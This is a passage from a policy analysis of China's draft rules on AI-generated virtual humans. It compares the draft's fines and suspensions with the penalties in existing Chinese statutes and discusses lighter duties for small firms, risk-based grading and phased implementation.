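The amounts match limits that the State Council set in November 2021, in a notice on the revised Administrative Penalty Law. Where no statute or State Council regulation yet covers a violation, a departmental rule can set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The limit is 200,000 yuan for violations that affect life and health or financial security and have harmful consequences. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to set a higher fine.

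Article 24 therefore reaches the normal ceiling in both ranges but does not use all the power available. CTILS describes the higher range as covering only life and health. If an avatar persuaded pensioners to put their savings into a fake fund, the maximum fine under the draft would be 100,000 yuan, although the notice might have allowed twice as much. Fraud is one of the main reasons for the draft, so the CAC should consider adding financial harm to the higher range.

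The suspension of services has a weaker legal basis than the fines. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule can create only warnings, public criticism and fines. A suspension is safe from challenge if the company has also broken a statute that allows one. A company whose only violation was failing to display an anti-addiction prompt could argue that the CAC had no power to suspend its service. A large shop would have reason to argue this, because it could lose far more from a week offline before Singles' Day than from the maximum fine.

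#### Larger penalties in other laws

A fine of 100,000 yuan is less than half what the voice actor won in the 2024 Beijing case, and a profitable seller might treat it as a business expense. Companies face much higher fines under the statutes the draft builds on.

Article 66 of the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. The people responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan and banned from senior posts. A company that cloned hundreds of people's faces without consent would risk these penalties whether or not the draft takes effect.

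The Cybersecurity Law is now also stricter, though less so than the CAC once proposed. *简评《关于修改〈中华人民共和国网络安全法〉的决定（征求意见稿）》* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2022) describes a plan to raise the law's maximum fines to the PIPL's level. The amendment that took effect in January 2026 set the top fine at 10 million yuan, for the most serious failures of security or content control. The Advertising Law sets fines for false advertising at three to five times the cost of the advertisement, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if that cost can't be calculated, and more in serious cases.

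Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the authorities may not fine a company twice for the same act. If several rules apply, they use the one with the highest fine. Article 24 would therefore matter most for duties that no statute covers, such as keeping the "digital human" notice on a figure made without AI. For using someone's face without consent, false advertising and serious security failures, the statutes would usually determine the fine.

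### Lighter duties for small firms

CTILS criticises the draft as "one-size-fits-all". Large platforms already have automated filters and teams of reviewers because earlier rules require them. A small platform would have to build these from nothing, which could slow its growth or drive it out of the market. CTILS therefore recommends varying the duties by a company's size, number of users and level of risk.

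Its model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets online platforms' duties according to their size. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from several of these duties. The strictest duties, including yearly assessments of risks to society, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The draft's rule that staffing should match the scale of the business addresses only part of this criticism. A studio with four employees could give one of them responsibility for reviewing content, while a national platform would need a department. Smaller companies would need fewer staff for each duty, but they would still have to carry out all of them.

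The CAC has shown elsewhere that it can write more generous rules. On 3 April 2026, the same day as the virtual human draft, it proposed simpler data duties for organisations that handle the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people. CMS's *China seeks public comments for Draft Rules on Simplified Personal Information Protection* (2026) describes the main concessions. A small organisation could:

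- use ready-made forms for its audits and impact assessments
- audit itself only once every five years
- adopt standard data rules written by a platform or an industrial park
- avoid a penalty for a minor violation that it corrects promptly, if the violation caused no harm or was its first

An avatar studio that has cloned 40 presenters could easily qualify for these concessions, unless it also handles the data of large numbers of shoppers. But the concessions cover only personal data, so they would not help the studio with content review, security assessments or the on-screen label. The final virtual human rules could give small providers similar help, with a standard emergency plan and a short assessment form.

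However, the most important duties, which are to obtain consent, label the figure and stop illegal use, should apply to everyone regardless of size. Three people with a cheap app can copy a film star's face and defraud thousands of viewers, while a large company's avatar may only explain how to return a parcel. Lighter treatment makes more sense for paperwork, staffing and routine assessments.

Chen's proposal to grade services by risk avoids the problem with grading them by size, since a medical avatar would face strict supervision even if its maker were tiny. Chen also wants developers to build protections into the software, such as warnings before sensitive operations and time limits for minors. That would help small firms, because a shop that rents an avatar would not have to design its own protections.

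The licence that Chen proposes for high-risk uses would be harder to introduce, because the CAC cannot create a new licence in a departmental rule. It could require the licences that hospitals and brokers already need, but the State Council or the legislature would have to create one specifically for virtual humans.

CTILS also asks for phased implementation, with regular reviews so that the CAC can adjust the rules as the technology changes. Experience with the companion-AI measures supports this. They took effect about three months after publication, and on the day they took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Xinhua that supporting standards and more detailed supervision were still needed. Those measures also encourage companies to test products in a government-backed sandbox, a provision that the accounts of the virtual human draft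 do not mention.

The bans on fraud and unauthorised copying in the virtual human rules do not need a delayed start, because such conduct is already illegal. The CAC could give small providers and individual users an extra six months or a year to set up monitoring and emergency plans, and publish the forms and standards before that period begins.
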